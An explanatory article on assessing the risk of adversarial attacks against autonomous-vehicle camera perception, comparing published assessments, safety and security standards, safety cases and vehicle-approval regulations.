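An assessor might dismiss the move-in attack because anyone can make a car stop by throwing a box in front of it. Breier and Hou give a precise test for such arguments. One attack path *dominates* another if it can cause all the same damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. The dominated path can't raise the risk rating, because the dominating path already determines it.

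The test was designed for attacks on hardware, but it works here too. For a single rear-end crash, the box probably dominates the pattern. It may not dominate if the damage scenario is every passing vehicle in a fleet braking for a week, because somebody would soon remove the box. The move-out attack has no equally simple substitute, because the software can still detect a real car left in the lane.

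### What a complete assessment states

A risk value alone does not allow anyone to check the reasoning behind it. A complete assessment also records the following, with the move-out case as an example:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Driving situation | driverless car on a dry city street |
| Object and error type | stationary car in the lane, reported at the kerb |
| Duration against the time available | up to 2.7 s to hide the car throughout the critical window |
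| Speeds and gaps | 50 km/h, detection possible at 60 m, last braking point at 23 m |
| Other road users | people in or near the stopped car, traffic in the next lane |
| Safeguards credited | LiDAR check, if tests show that it overrides a false camera position |
| Evidence | ControlLoc: 70.5% success outdoors, then 72.1% collisions in simulation |
| Uncertainty | one detector and one tracker outdoors, neither from this vehicle |
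| Remaining risk | collision probability per attempt, and who accepted it |
| Monitoring in service | logs of sensor disagreements, watch for new published attacks |

If a LiDAR check prevented 80% of ControlLoc's collisions, the share of attempts that end in a collision would fall from about 51% to 10%. This holds only if the attacker doesn't also target the LiDAR.

Assessors can easily overstate the entry for safeguards. Breier and Hou propose giving no credit for a component's resistance until evidence exists, and they don't count a description of the design as evidence. Depending on the case, they let the assessor argue for the resistance, require the supplier to document it with a summary of test results, or require reviewable tests on production-like hardware to demonstrate it. They require these tests when the impact is major or severe and the result extends beyond one vehicle, for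 example because many units share the same secret. By analogy, a pattern that fools every car with the same detector would also require them, and a supplier's statement that its software "combines camera and LiDAR" would earn no credit.

### How do published assessments compare?

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) comes closest to the worked example. The researchers applied ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 side by side to camera perception in Level 3 and 4 vehicles. In one threat scenario, which resembles a removal or move-out, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. They rated its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close, and its risk as high. They rated an object inserted to cause a wrong driving decision as medium risk and low feasibility, reasoning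 that monitoring could detect it.

Two of these judgements depend heavily on unstated assumptions. Pavlitska and colleagues rated false obstacles C2 because a driver might regain control, but rated adversarial inputs C3 because a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on. Both hazards can occur in the same vehicle, so part of the difference comes from whether a driver is assumed. The low feasibility rating for inserted objects also assumes monitoring that a vehicle may not have. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, based on their own judgement instead of incident data or a wider group of experts.

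Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, rated published attacks on cameras. Of the 38 attacks in their results, 13 had a high risk (4 or 5), 12 a medium risk (3) and 13 a low risk (1 or 2). They calculated:

risk = 5 × impact × feasibility ÷ 16

Impact and feasibility each range from 1 to 4, and the resulting risk score is rounded, with a minimum of 1. The printed formula rounds too early and could produce only 1 or 5, but the paper's risk matrix is consistent with rounding at the end. A severe attack with very low feasibility scores 1, compared with 2 in the standard's example matrix.

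They also changed the feasibility factors. They left out elapsed time, which can contribute up to 19 points, and based the window of opportunity on the attack's range. An attack that works from up to 100 metres away counts as having unlimited opportunity, even if the right traffic situation arises only once a day.

A third assessment, *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), reviewed 56 papers on physical attacks and scored how likely people are to use each of eight types. Printed images, patches and camouflage scored highest. Lasers can be very effective, but one set-up costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. Kühr and colleagues ranked attacks in nearly the opposite order, giving two projection attacks the top risk value of 5 and several attacks with stickers or specially made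 objects only 1 or 2.

The main reason is how Kühr and colleagues score knowledge of the detector. They add 11 points when an attacker needs full access to the model's internals. An attack that also needs an expert and specialised equipment then scores 21, which means low feasibility. But the standard bases this factor on how hard the information is to obtain. An open-source detector's internals are public, so they add no points, and the same attack scores 10, which means high feasibility. Many published perception attacks target open-source software.

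| Assessment | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | hazards, threats, ratings under two standards, possible treatments | duration, speeds, gaps, measured success rates |
| Kühr and colleagues | impact, attacker's knowledge, expertise, equipment and distance | preparation time, vehicle speed, following traffic |
| Chakraborty and Chen | likelihood of use, based on factors such as cost, ease and visibility | how much harm the attack would do |

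None of the three compares how long an attack lasts with the time a vehicle has to react, so none can distinguish a harmless flicker from an error that causes a crash. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) rated the exposure and severity of attacks across the whole driving system. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that this was not a complete threat analysis either.

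### Where the standards leave gaps

#### An attacker chooses the moment

Exposure measures how often a driving situation occurs, so a rare situation lowers the ASIL even if an attacker can wait for it. For example, a severe crash that nobody can control (S3, C3) is rated ASIL B if it happens in a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time (E2). If the attacker can always wait for that situation, E4 would describe the exposure better, and the rating would rise to ASIL D.

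ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem by basing the risk value on feasibility instead of exposure. An attacker's wait for the right moment then counts as part of the window of opportunity. The problem returns if a security team uses the safety team's ASIL to measure impact, because the ASIL already includes the low exposure rating, so the security team should copy only the severity rating.

#### Ratings go out of date

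Equipment that is bespoke today may become specialised in a few years and standard after that, which would take 7 points off the total. An attack that scores 20 would then score 13, and its feasibility rating would rise from low to high without any change to the vehicle. Publishing a method can lower the score further, as in Breier and Hou's example, where it drops by 16 points.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information for new risk assessments until support for the vehicle ends, and lists new attack technologies as a reason. Breier and Hou suggest reopening a decision after a change in the design or the expected attackers, a new secret or security decision in the system, or a published attack on a similar component. For perception, a new detector model should count as a change in the design, since camouflage made for one detector barely affected others in tests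 by Ju and colleagues. A new model might resist an old pattern better but be more vulnerable to another.

#### Each team may leave the case to the other

Both the safety assessment and the security assessment can miss an attack that uses a printed pattern. A safety engineer can correctly argue that ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, while a security engineer may see no intrusion because nobody has entered the vehicle's network or changed its software.

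ISO/SAE 21434 notes that coordination with other disciplines can support the analysis of specific risks, but that note does not require every case to be assigned to someone. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, in which the safety and security teams start from the same description of the system and compare their results. In the worked example, the safety team would record that unusual surfaces shift a vehicle's reported position, and the security team would ask who could produce such a surface on purpose. Both teams could then use evidence from the same test drives.

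### AI components and safety cases

The three standards were not written specifically for neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for vehicle systems that use AI, mainly machine learning. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and *output insufficiencies*, which include incorrect bounding boxes from a detector. It also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as object detection by roadside equipment, but not the development of that equipment. Pavlitska and colleagues list redundancy and robustness testing among the measures it recommends.

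ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Such an argument and its evidence make up a *safety case*. The counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434 is the *cybersecurity case*. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard explicitly includes adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification for safety claims.

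For the move-out case, part of a safety case might look like this:

1. The claim is that a false camera position will not make the vehicle hit a stationary car.
2. The argument is that an independent LiDAR check restores the true position before the last braking point.
3. The evidence is a set of closed-loop tests in which the attack starts at the worst moment, with the production software deciding between camera and LiDAR.
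4. The known weaknesses are an attack on both sensors, a target that returns few laser points, and an alarm that comes too late.

The amount of testing limits how strong the safety claim can be. If 300 independent attacks cause no collision, the true collision rate is probably below 1% (3 ÷ 300). This bound applies only to the kinds of attacks and roads tested, not to new methods an attacker might find, so the fourth step needs as much attention as the third.

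By February 2026, ISO had marked ISO 26262-3, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. The existing editions stay valid until new ones replace them, so an assessment should name the edition it follows.

### What the law requires

ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The legal duty to assess attacks comes mostly from vehicle approval rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
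|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle | in force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | a certified system for managing software updates | in force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | safety rules, driver monitoring and data recording for automated lane keeping on motorways | in force since January 2021 |
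| EU Regulation 2018/858 | approval of vehicles and components before sale | applies since September 2020 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | approval rules for fully automated vehicles | in force since September 2022 |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | a cybersecurity management system and technical tests | applies to new vehicle types since January 2026 |

Regulation No. 155 is the most relevant to perception attacks. NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that manufacturers must keep assessing risks, watch for vulnerabilities, plan for incidents and manage their suppliers' security throughout the vehicle's life. A rating made at launch and never revisited would therefore not be enough. Regulation No. 156 matters once a manufacturer has a fix, because a retrained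 detector reaches existing cars through a software update. The data recorded under Regulation No. 157 can help investigators establish what the automated system and the driver did before a crash.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers have traditionally certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as in the braking cases described earlier. A weakness in perception can lead to a recall if it creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no one has exploited it. But investigators usually start from complaints and crashes, so an attack that researchers have demonstrated only on a test track is less likely to prompt action.

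The EU assessment identified 107 risks for connected and automated vehicles and ranked 14 of them as top risks. It concluded that approval rules address many of the top risks but can't cover them all. Its main concern was that suppliers under pressure from a foreign government could misuse their legitimate access to a vehicle or hide harmful changes in a normal update. A supplier of perception software could cause a move-in or move-out error this way, without any pattern, laser or mirror at the roadside. The assessment recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for systems that make driving decisions or control the vehicle, but this is not legally binding.
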